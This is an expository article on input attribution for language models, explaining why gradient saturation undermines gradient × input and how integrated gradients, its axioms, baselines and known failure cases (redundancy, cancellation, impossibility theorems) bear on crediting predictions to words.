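# Gradient saturation in language models and the case for integrated gradients

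## What it means to credit a prediction to its words

Input attribution methods work out which words in a text led a language model to its output. They give each word a score that is positive if the word pushed towards the output, negative if it pushed the other way, and near zero if it made little difference. Many of these methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. They can fail because of gradient saturation, where the output depends on a word but barely responds to small changes around the current input, so the gradient at that word is close to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the standard remedy, integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

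Attribution can expose cues that nobody intended a model to use. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, it gave most of the credit to words a person would choose, such as "how many" in questions about numbers. But they also found that the name "charles" triggered the yes/no category.

### From words to probabilities

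A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word in the film review "dull but charming" is one token. A language model only predicts the next token, so a user who wants it to judge the review's sentiment has to phrase the task as a sentence to complete. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) use this kind of prompt, which for this review would be "The sentiment of the review 'dull but charming' is". The model's answer is whichever of "positive" and "negative" it rates as more likely to come next.

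The model first looks up each token of the prompt in its vocabulary and replaces it with that token's embedding, a list of numbers fixed by training. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) compares six open models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and 4,096 numbers per embedding, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which has 201,088 tokens and 2,880 numbers per embedding.

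The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the Llama model and 24 in gpt-oss-20B. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer layer as two additions to a running vector that the model keeps at each position in the text. The first addition comes from attention. At each position, attention assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then adds up information from them in proportion to the weights. This is how the vector at the end of the prompt comes to reflect the word "charming" several tokens back. The second addition comes from a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Before each step, normalization rescales the vector to a standard size, which helps keep training stable. Attention and normalization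 also alter the gradients that pass back through them.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix and gets a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and n is the size of the vocabulary. Exponentiation makes every term positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Suppose "positive" gets a logit of 4 and "negative" a logit of 2, and ignore all other tokens. The exponentials are 54.6 and 7.4, so the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding the same amount to both logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the difference between logits. Attention also uses the softmax to produce its weights.

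### The target and the baseline

To credit a prediction to its words, we first have to express the prediction as a single number, called the target. There are at least four possible targets for the review: the logit of "positive" (4), its probability (0.88), the logarithm of that probability (−0.13), and the difference between the two logits (2). They are not interchangeable, because raising both logits by 1 would raise the first target by 1 and leave the other three unchanged.

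The choice of target varies in practice. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the options in Captum, an open-source library for explaining models. If the user specifies an answer, Captum uses the answer's log-probability as the target, summing the log-probabilities of its tokens if there are several. Users can also supply their own function.

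An attribution is a list of contributions to the target, one for each feature of the input. In a language model, the features are the individual numbers in the embeddings, and a token's score is usually the sum of the contributions from its embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues' formal definition also includes a baseline, a neutral input to compare with the real one. They justify the baseline by the way people assign blame. When people say that something caused an outcome, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents the absence of that cause.

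A black picture represents missing input fairly well for images, but it is much less clear what should represent a missing word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word, though they acknowledge that no real text corresponds to it. Another common choice is the padding token, a filler used to make texts the same length. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects to both because an ordinary next-token model never learned to treat either as missing information. The model in that paper was trained to fill in masked tokens, so its mask token stood for missing information throughout training.

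Another approach is to replace a word with one that keeps the text natural. Miglani and colleagues advise replacing the name of a city with another city, for instance, so that the sentence still makes sense. The attribution then measures something narrower. Comparing "charming" with "tedious" measures the effect of having the first word rather than the second, while comparing it with a zero embedding is an attempt to measure the effect of having the word at all.

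The baseline can also be a shorter prompt. Miglani and colleagues asked a model to classify an enthusiastic film review, with four worked examples placed before the review. Their baseline was the same prompt without the examples. They scored the examples with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an item over many orders in which the items could be added. All four examples lowered the model's confidence in "Positive", and the largest drop, 0.28, came from an example that was also a rave review.

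### Ablation and the gradient

The most direct way to measure a word's contribution is ablation, which means removing the word or replacing it with the baseline, running the model again and measuring how much the target changes. If the logit difference for "dull but charming" is 2 and falls to −1.5 without "charming", the word contributes 3.5 by this measure.

Ablation can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training, such as the incomplete review "dull but". It is also slow because every token needs its own run, so a prompt of a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs on top of the original one.

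The gradient takes far less computation. For each number in each embedding, it gives the rate at which the target would change if that number changed slightly and everything else stayed the same. The backpropagation algorithm computes all of these rates in a single backward pass through the model, whatever the length of the prompt. It must stop at the embeddings because, as Miglani and colleagues note, the lookup that turns a token into its embedding is not differentiable.

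The gradient at "charming" in the Llama model is a list of 4,096 rates, which an analyst must reduce to one score. One option is the list's length as a vector, which shows how sensitive the target is to that token but has no sign. The other is gradient × input, which multiplies each number in the embedding by its rate and adds up the products. The score of token i is then eᵢ · gᵢ, where eᵢ is the token's embedding and gᵢ is the gradient of the target with respect to it. Ferrando and colleagues describe this step as converting sensitivity into an estimate of importance.

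### A linear model with three words

The case for gradient × input is clearest in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that people routinely debug a linear model's predictions by looking at each coefficient times its feature value. The gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficient in a deep network, so multiplying it by the input is a sensible place to start.

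A toy classifier represents each word with an embedding of two numbers. For each word, it computes 3 times the first number plus 1 times the second. It then sums the results for the three words and adds a constant of 0.3. The total serves as the logit difference, so a total above zero means "positive".

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient × input | Total with the word's embedding set to zero |
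|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | (−1, 1) | (3, 1) | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| but | (0.1, −0.1) | (3, 1) | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| charming | (1, 0.5) | (3, 1) | 3.5 | −1.5 |

The total for the whole review is −2.0 + 0.2 + 3.5 + 0.3 = 2.0. Gradient × input gives each word's exact share of this total. For example, it assigns −2.0 to "dull", and setting that word's embedding to zero raises the total by 2.0, to 4.0. The three shares sum to 1.7, which is the difference between the review's total and the 0.3 that the classifier returns when all three embeddings are zero.

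With another baseline, the calculation is the same except that the gradient multiplies the embedding minus the baseline. If the baseline at every position is the embedding of "but", the shares become −2.2, 0 and 3.3, even though the classifier is the same.

The gradient column is identical for all three words, so the gradient alone cannot distinguish "dull" from "charming". It measures the effect of a small change to an embedding, which in this classifier is the same whichever word's embedding changes. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses two investments to show how this effect differs from a contribution to the result. The final capital is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the gradient and choose the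 second. But if the investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first would account for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for only 10,000. Crediting a prediction to its words means measuring contributions of this kind, which is why multiplying the gradient by the input matters.

Ancona and colleagues also proved that in a linear model, gradient × input, ablation and integrated gradients produce the same attributions if they share a baseline of zero. They then trained a very shallow network to classify IMDB film reviews and found that the methods agreed almost perfectly, because each word contributed to the output more or less independently of its context.

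A transformer is not linear, and there gradient × input is an estimate. It takes the slope of the target at the real input and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the baseline:

target with the word − target with the baseline in its place ≈ (eᵢ − bᵢ) · gᵢ

where bᵢ is the baseline embedding. With bᵢ at zero, the right-hand side is gradient × input. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the approximation in this form to find out which tokens of an answer earned the score that a reward model, a model trained to grade answers, gave it. Replacing the tokens one by one would take as many runs as there are tokens, and the gradient replaces them with one backward pass. Cost is also a reason why *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions on multiple-choice questions, has gradient × input as its default method. The saving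 is real, but it depends on the slope at one point being a fair guide to the whole distance.

In text that distance is never small. A writer can replace "charming" with "pleasant" but cannot move it slightly towards "pleasant", the way a pixel can be made slightly darker. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, define the sensitivity of an output to a token by letting the size of the change shrink towards zero, but note that for someone who can only edit the text, the smallest possible change is a swap for the nearest other token. That token is usually far away. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaCO*, measured the angles between embeddings in eight models and found that at least 94% of pairs were nearly perpendicular. Even the closest match to a token had an average cosine of only 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model, where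 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. At those angles, the distance to any other token is at least 87% to 97% of the embedding's own length, so swapping in the nearest neighbour is nearly as big a move as deleting the embedding. The points in between are not words, and Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, stress that training prepared the model for the embeddings of actual words. The gradient is still well defined at "charming", because the model's arithmetic accepts any list of numbers, but it describes tiny moves into a region where there is almost never another word.

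Using the gradient to credit words therefore assumes that the target's response to a tiny change is a guide to its response to a large one. This assumption always holds in the toy classifier. In a transformer, the target might fall sharply if "charming" were removed but barely change when the word's embedding shifts slightly. Gradient × input would then give the word almost no credit.

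## The argument that a flat output can hide an important input

Sundararajan and colleagues made the standard argument against the plain gradient. An attribution compares the real input with a baseline. If the two differ in only one feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature caused the difference, so it must get some credit. But the output can be flat around the real input. The gradient there is then zero, so the feature gets no credit even though it caused the whole difference.

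The sensitivity axiom applies to a function F from the input features to the target. If the real input x and the baseline x′ differ in exactly one feature and F(x) ≠ F(x′), the axiom requires that feature's attribution to be nonzero.

Sundararajan and colleagues show that gradients break the axiom with a network that has a single input and a single ReLU, a common building block that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The network computes

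f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x up to x = 1. Beyond 1, the ReLU returns zero and the output stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the real input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x is the only feature that could have raised it. But the slope at 2 is zero, so gradient × input gives x a score of 2 × 0 = 0.

A word could be in the same position: "charming" might carry praise of strength 2 in a model that stops counting praise at 1.

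The example proves only that this can happen. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had made the same argument a year earlier in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), where they also measured saturation in an image classifier.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation already avoided this problem by replacing the slope at each unit with a large step that can jump over a flat region. Sundararajan and colleagues rejected both methods because they violate implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. They built two small networks that compute the same function with different wiring, and each method gave the two networks different attributions. Gradients meet the requirement because they depend only on the function a network computes. Integrated gradients was designed to keep this property while also satisfying the sensitivity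 axiom.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to its real value and averages the gradient on the way. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α is the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. All features move together, so at α = 0.5 every number in every embedding is halfway from its baseline value to its real value. The scores for a token's embedding sum to (eᵢ − bᵢ) · ḡᵢ, where ḡᵢ is the average gradient at that token along the line. Gradient × input uses the same formula, but with the gradient at α = 1 in place of the average.

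In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

For a real network nobody can work out the integral exactly, so a program replaces it with a Riemann sum, an average over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

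With m = 1, the only point is the real input, so the formula reduces to gradient × input, with the input measured from the baseline. With five steps, the ReLU example has gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which give a score of 0.8. With 25 steps, the score is 0.96.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. For a thousand-token prompt, integrated gradients with 100 steps is much slower than gradient × input but needs far fewer passes than removing the tokens one at a time.

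### Why the scores add up

Integrated gradients satisfies a further axiom, completeness: the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). The proof follows the target along the line. Let h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), so that h(0) is the target at the baseline and h(1) is the target at the real input. By the chain rule, the slope of h is the sum of each feature's gradient times the distance that the feature travels:

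h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

The fundamental theorem of calculus states that the integral of a slope is the total change. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 therefore gives

F(x) − F(x′) = h(1) − h(0) = Σᵢ IGᵢ

Completeness also lets users check whether they have taken enough steps. If the scores do not add up to the difference in the target, the sum has too few steps. In the ReLU example, five steps leave a gap of 0.2.

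Sensitivity follows from completeness together with the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If only one feature differs from the baseline, this factor is zero for all the others, so they score zero. Completeness requires the scores to sum to F(x) − F(x′), so the feature that differs gets the entire difference. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that completeness implies sensitivity, but *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that this is not true of attribution methods in general. For example, a method that always gives the whole difference to the first feature is complete, but it fails sensitivity when only the second feature differs.

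The proof also needs the function to be reasonably smooth. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this assumption is too weak. One counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero at almost every point, so averaging the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions whose steepness is limited and which have a gradient at almost every point of the path itself.

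Even simple functions can fail the condition on the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The function has a kink wherever the two features are equal, and they are equal along the whole line, so the gradient does not exist there and the scores are undefined. This matters little for language models, since the softmax is smooth and many models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs.

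### A slope and a contribution

At x = 2 in the ReLU example, a gradient of zero is correct because a small change to x would not change the output. This is useful to anyone who wants to know whether a prediction is stable. The gradient fails only as a measure of how much x contributed relative to the baseline, which is how Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution from the start.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend the definition by comparing it to speed. They argue that a car's speed means nothing without something stationary to measure it against, and that a gradient has no clearly defined baseline. This is a good reason to require a baseline when dividing up credit, since there has to be a difference to divide, but the gradient can still be used to measure the effect of small changes.

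Small changes to a token's embedding have little practical meaning in text, because even the nearest other token is usually far away. Someone who wants to attribute an output to particular words therefore has good reason to compare the text with a baseline.

The sensitivity axiom is harder to apply to text because it covers only inputs that differ from the baseline in one feature. With an all-zero baseline, "dull but charming" differs at all three tokens, or 12,288 embedding values in Llama 3.1 8B, so the axiom places no requirement on its scores.

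If the baseline differs from the review only at "charming", completeness ensures that integrated gradients gives "charming" the full effect of replacing it, which is 3.5 in the toy classifier. Ablation produces the same 3.5 with one extra run of the model and no gradients, so integration is unnecessary in the one-token case that the axiom would cover. Integration becomes useful when many tokens change at once, and there the case for it depends on completeness.

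Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat completeness as part of what attribution means, so an attribution must apportion the entire difference between the two outputs. Ablation does not do this, and Sundararajan and colleagues noted in 2016 that it can credit too much or too little when features interact. If a model answers "Paris" only when the prompt contains both "capital" and "France", removing either word eliminates that answer, so ablation credits each word with the full difference.

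### What completeness leaves open

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the tokens. A method could divide it equally, or assign all of it to the first token, and still be complete.

Integrated gradients divides the change in output among the features, and each feature's share depends on the choice of a straight path from the baseline to the input. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the product x₁x₂, which rises from 0 at a baseline of (0, 0) to 1 at an input of (1, 1). On the straight path, each feature gets ½. If x₁ instead moves to 1 first while x₂ stays at 0, the output does not change until x₂ starts to move, so x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 0. Both results satisfy completeness, since the shares add up to the total change in output.

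Scores can also be large but mostly cancel out. For example, 50 and −48 have the same sum as 1 and 1. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) compares this to a ledger that balances only because of hidden offsetting entries, and proposes a further axiom to rule it out. But offsetting scores can be correct, as in the toy classifier, where "dull" and "charming" push the output in opposite directions and score −2.0 and 3.5.

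If completeness cannot settle the shares, other axioms have to. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that a few reasonable axioms lead to integrated gradients. They began with path methods, which integrate the gradient along any path from the baseline to the input. All path methods are complete, by much the same proof as for the straight line. They then stated that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and two further axioms:

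- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Sundararajan and colleagues added a symmetry requirement to pick out the straight line, and stated that integrated gradients is the only path method that meets it. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. The requirement is that symmetric features get equal scores if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

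The mathematics came from economics, where the problem is to divide the cost of a shared project among participants with different demands. The cost is the counterpart of the model's output, and each participant's share is the counterpart of an attribution. Integrated gradients corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. The theorem about path methods came from Eric Friedman's 2004 paper on cost sharing.

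Lundstrom and colleagues showed that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem is about sharing the cost of a project, which never falls as demand rises, so it covers only functions that never decrease and shares that are never negative. A network's output can decrease and its attributions can be negative, which allows paths that double back on themselves. Such paths satisfy all four axioms, but they can give a feature a negative score even when the output never falls as features move towards their real values. No average of paths that only move forward can do that, so the claim as Lundstrom and colleagues interpret it is false.

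They repaired the result by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if moving features towards their real values never lowers the output. The remaining methods average over paths that never move a feature back towards its baseline. Integrated gradients is one of them, but so is the Shapley value, whose paths switch the features to their real values one at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2017 that averaging over several paths would admit the Shapley value. They objected that it takes a lot of computation and that it mixes real and baseline features into inputs unlike any in training.

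The claim about symmetry also failed. Lerma and Lucas constructed a rule that uses the straight line whenever the symmetry axiom applies and a curve otherwise. They admitted that the rule was artificial and saw no reason to prefer it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the claim by adding an axiom that attributions must not depend on a feature's units, so they are the same whether a temperature input is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Among path methods whose paths never double back, only integrated gradients satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. They also proved that several other sets of axioms single it out among attribution methods more generally.

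Integrated gradients is therefore unique given the right axioms, but it is hard to decide whether those axioms suit the problem. Symmetry, for instance, rarely applies in a language model, because word order matters and swapping two numbers from different embeddings will almost always change some output.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show how much the choice of attribution method can matter by comparing two methods on the function x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 2). Integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the total to x₁, because x₁ appears in the product 100 times. The Shapley value gives half to each feature, because setting either to zero brings the output to zero. They find integrated gradients' answer fairer, but think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that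 when two methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, because each is right by its own axioms.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the axioms are too restrictive because they push different methods towards similar scores. They prove that for smooth models, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom equals gradient × input plus a remainder. Under mild conditions, this remainder is small if the output has little curvature.

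This objection is weaker where the output saturates, because an output that rises and then goes flat has to bend. In the ReLU example, gradient × input is 0 and the remainder is the full score of 1. The theorem's bound on the remainder also grows with the number of features, and a thousand-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B has about four million features. The theorem therefore does not show that integrated gradients and gradient × input agree on long texts.

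### When integrated gradients misses a necessary input

Sundararajan and colleagues describe a harder case for their method, the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its two inputs. It is a simple model of a prediction that needs two pieces of evidence and is only as strong as the weaker one. The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the real input (1, 3).

On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ = α and x₂ = 3α. Since x₁ is smaller everywhere past the baseline, the output equals x₁, and the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Integrated gradients therefore gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Yet the output also depends on x₂, since setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to min(1, 0) = 0.

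| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Ablation | 1 | 1 | 2 |

This is very close to the complaint against the plain gradient. The output at (1, 3) is flat in x₂, so x₂ gets no credit, even though a large enough change to x₂ would destroy the output. Integrating along the path does not help, because the path never passes through a region where x₂ matters.

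Integrated gradients breaks no axiom here, because the sensitivity axiom applies only when a single feature differs from the baseline, and here both do. If the baseline were (1, 0), only x₂ would differ. The output would then rise with x₂ over the first third of the line, and integrated gradients would give x₂ a score of 3 × ⅓ = 1. The same feature of the same input can get all the credit or none, depending on whether the other feature starts at its real value or at zero. The choice of baseline therefore matters when the method is applied to text.

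Sundararajan and colleagues call x₁ the critical variable and consider the choice between their result and the Shapley value's equal split somewhat subjective. Their view has some merit, because only x₁ limits the output at (1, 3), while x₂ is 2 units larger than it needs to be. Someone who wants to raise the output would have to increase x₁.

But that is a reason to care about small changes, and the case for integrated gradients began with a decision to set them aside. If features are judged by comparison with a baseline, it is hard to justify giving zero credit to a feature whose removal eliminates the output. In the "Paris" example, "France" would get no credit because the evidence from "capital" happened to be weaker.

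The scores can also change abruptly when the input barely changes. At (1, 1.01), x₁ is smaller and gets all the credit, but at (1, 0.99), x₂ gets all of it. Lundstrom and colleagues proved more generally that integrated gradients can be extremely sensitive to small input changes when a network contains ReLU or max functions. A smooth version of the minimum would make the switch gradual and give x₂ a small score at (1, 3), but x₁ would still get most of the credit.

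### The impossibility theorems

The min example shows one bad score for one function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a much broader result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They showed that any method that is both complete and linear can fail to do better than random guessing when someone uses its scores to infer how a model behaves. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods that use the Shapley value.

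The theorems assume a moderately rich class of models, which roughly means that the class includes models that behave one way near the real input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

A single feature is enough to see how this causes trouble. Take a baseline of 0, a real input of 2, and three models:

- The ReLU example, which rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat.
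- The straight line x/2, which is still rising at x = 2.
- A model that rises to 2 at x = 1 and then falls, reaching 1 at x = 2.

All three outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in each model. But a slight increase in x would leave the first output unchanged, raise the second and lower the third. The plain gradient is 0, 0.5 and −1 respectively, so it distinguishes the three models where the score does not.

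With one feature, completeness alone produces this result. Adding features does not necessarily change it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that if a model has many features but uses only one, any method that satisfies completeness and the dummy axiom must attribute the whole difference to that feature, so the three models would look identical again.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that satisfying completeness and linearity does not make an attribution method's scores a reliable guide to the model's behaviour. The two axioms do not contradict each other, since integrated gradients satisfies both, but the theorems are easy to misread that way. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarize them as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

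One reply from defenders of integrated gradients is that the theorems describe the worst case. They prove that misleading models exist within a rich class, but not how often a trained language model behaves like one. Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tabular data and images, so their results do not settle the question for text either.

Defenders can also point out that this objection does not apply to linear models. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its slope between the baseline and the input is also its slope at the input. A model that is nearly linear along the path should be fairly safe for the same reason, but for such a model gradient × input gives almost the same scores with much less computation. The reply does not cover models whose output saturates, because their slope changes along the path, and these are the models for which integrated gradients is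 supposed to be most useful.

The most direct reply is that the theorems test the method for a purpose it was not designed for. They concern the model's behaviour around the real input, whereas integrated gradients divides the difference between the input and a baseline. This reply describes the method fairly and matches the distinction between a slope and a contribution, but it also limits what users can do with the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to common uses of attribution, such as finding out whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature, or telling someone what to change to get a different decision. Both involve predicting what the model would do with another input.

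They advise defining the task first and then, where possible, running the model on the inputs that matter. For example, a reader can check whether the verdict on the film would stay the same without "charming" by deleting the word and running the model again.

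## Other reasons why an important word can have a small gradient

Deleting "charming" and rerunning the model can show that the word matters despite its near-zero gradient, but not why the gradient is so small. Saturation is one possible reason, but people often call other causes saturation too, and integrated gradients does not help equally with all of them. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, cite saturation and noisy gradients together as the motivation for integrated gradients.

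### What counts as saturation

To define saturation exactly for one token, replace its embedding eᵢ with the baseline bᵢ and leave the other tokens alone. The token is saturated if, at the real input and at every point near it,

‖gᵢ‖ × ‖eᵢ − bᵢ‖ ≪ |F(x) − F(x with bᵢ)|

The double bars mean a vector's length, and ≪ means "much smaller than". The right-hand side is the change ablation measures. The left-hand side is the largest change a slope of this size could produce over the distance to the baseline, whatever its direction. "Near" can mean within a tenth of that distance.

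The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there, meets this definition at x = 2 with a baseline of 0. The gradient is zero from 1.8 to 2.2, but setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1. Ablation detects the saturation because it moves x far enough to leave the flat region.

The definition also works for a group of tokens that move to their baselines together. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues looked for saturation of a whole input by scaling all the pixels of a photograph from zero (α = 0) to their real values (α = 1) and plotting an image classifier's score for its top category. The score levelled off in all thirty photographs they plotted, and in most by α = 0.2.

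A curve that levels off does not quite prove saturation. Its slope at α = 1 is the sum of the gradient × input scores, which can be zero because large positive and negative scores offset each other. For a photograph of a camera, Sundararajan and colleagues also plotted the absolute sizes of the gradients. These sizes were nearly zero at high α, so offsetting scores cannot explain the flat curve for that photograph.

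### Redundancy

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the paper on DeepLIFT, illustrate saturation with a different function:

y = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1)

Suppose x₁ and x₂ measure the strength of the praise in "charming" and "delightful", and y is their sum, capped at 1. If each is 1, the sum is 2, so y is 1 and both gradients are zero. Removing either word leaves a sum of 1, so y does not change. Removing both lowers y to 0.

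Shrikumar and colleagues present this as a case of saturation where both gradients and ablation fail. Under the definition above, the pair of words is saturated but neither word is saturated by itself, because replacing one word has no effect. Redundancy is a more precise name. The output is flat wherever the sum is at least 1, and removing one word only moves the input to the edge of that region, so testing for redundancy requires removing both words at once.

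Ferrando and colleagues give a rule for ablation that a token has no influence if removing it leaves the logit or probability unchanged. Redundancy is a counterexample to this rule too. Testing groups of words can detect redundancy, but it takes a lot of computation. A thousand-token prompt has 499,500 pairs of tokens, and testing pairs may not be enough because some predictions may have three or more words that each suffice.

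Integrated gradients avoids this search. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α, so y rises until α = 0.5 and then stays flat. The gradient for each word is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each word scores 0.5.

Integrated gradients does not always divide the credit like this. Suppose the model uses only the stronger word, so that y = min(max(x₁, x₂), 1), and the input is (3, 2). Either word alone would still bring y to 1. But x₁ is larger all along the line, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. A score of zero therefore does not rule out redundancy. Redundancy can also arise inside the model, when attention reads the same information from several positions.

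### Cancellation within a word

Gradient × input adds up thousands of products for each word, and positive and negative products can cancel. For example, if a word has the embedding (a, b) = (1, 1) and the target is 3a − 1.5b², the gradient is (3, −3). The products are then 3 and −3, so the word's score is 0, even though replacing the embedding with zeros lowers the target from 1.5 to 0.

The gradient is not small here. Its length is about 4.2 and the distance to the baseline is about 1.4, so the left-hand side of the definition is 6, well above the actual change of 1.5. Computing the gradient's length alongside the score distinguishes this case from saturation. Integrated gradients assigns 3 to the first number and −1.5 to the second, which correctly sum to 1.5.

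Cancellation sometimes gives the correct score. If the target were 3a − 3b, the gradient and the score would stay the same, but replacing the word with zeros would not change the target, so zero would be the word's correct contribution relative to that baseline.

*Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists another common way to get one score per word, which is to add up the gradient's numbers without multiplying them by the embedding. These numbers can also cancel out, as in 3 − 3 here.

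*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) provides evidence that such cancellation matters in practice. It studies models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compares the scores of matching words in English and four other languages. Averaging the signed products for each word gave a rank correlation between languages of only 0.06 for gradient × input and 0.19 for integrated gradients. Taking the length of the vector of products instead, which prevents cancellation, raised the correlations to 0.72 and 0.61. The difference between the two ways of combining products is still large for integrated gradients, so saturation is unlikely to be the main reason for it.

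But agreement across languages doesn't show that lengths identify the words the model relied on, because lengths could agree for other reasons, such as some words having longer embeddings. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, got the opposite result in a preliminary study with a different test, where gradient length did much worse than gradient × input. Length is useful for detecting cancellation, but it is not clearly a better attribution.

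Effects can also cancel between different routes through a model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studies gradient estimates of the effect of changing an internal part of a language model, and describes saturation and cancellation as unrelated reasons why such estimates miss important parts. Suppose a part raises the target by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

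The length test may not detect this kind of cancellation. If one route contributes a gradient of (3, 0) and another contributes (−3, 0), the total gradient is (0, 0), which has length 0. Kramár and colleagues instead block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

### Noisy gradients

A gradient can also be small by accident, because it changes erratically from point to point. Consider

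F(x) = x − sin(100πx) / (100π)

with a baseline of 0 and a real input of 1. This function never differs from the straight line F(x) = x by more than about 0.003. Its slope, however, is 1 − cos(100πx), which swings between 0 and 2. At x = 1 the slope is 0, so gradient × input gives a score of 0, although the output rose by 1. At x = 1.01 the slope is already 2, so the function is not flat around the input and does not meet the definition of saturation.

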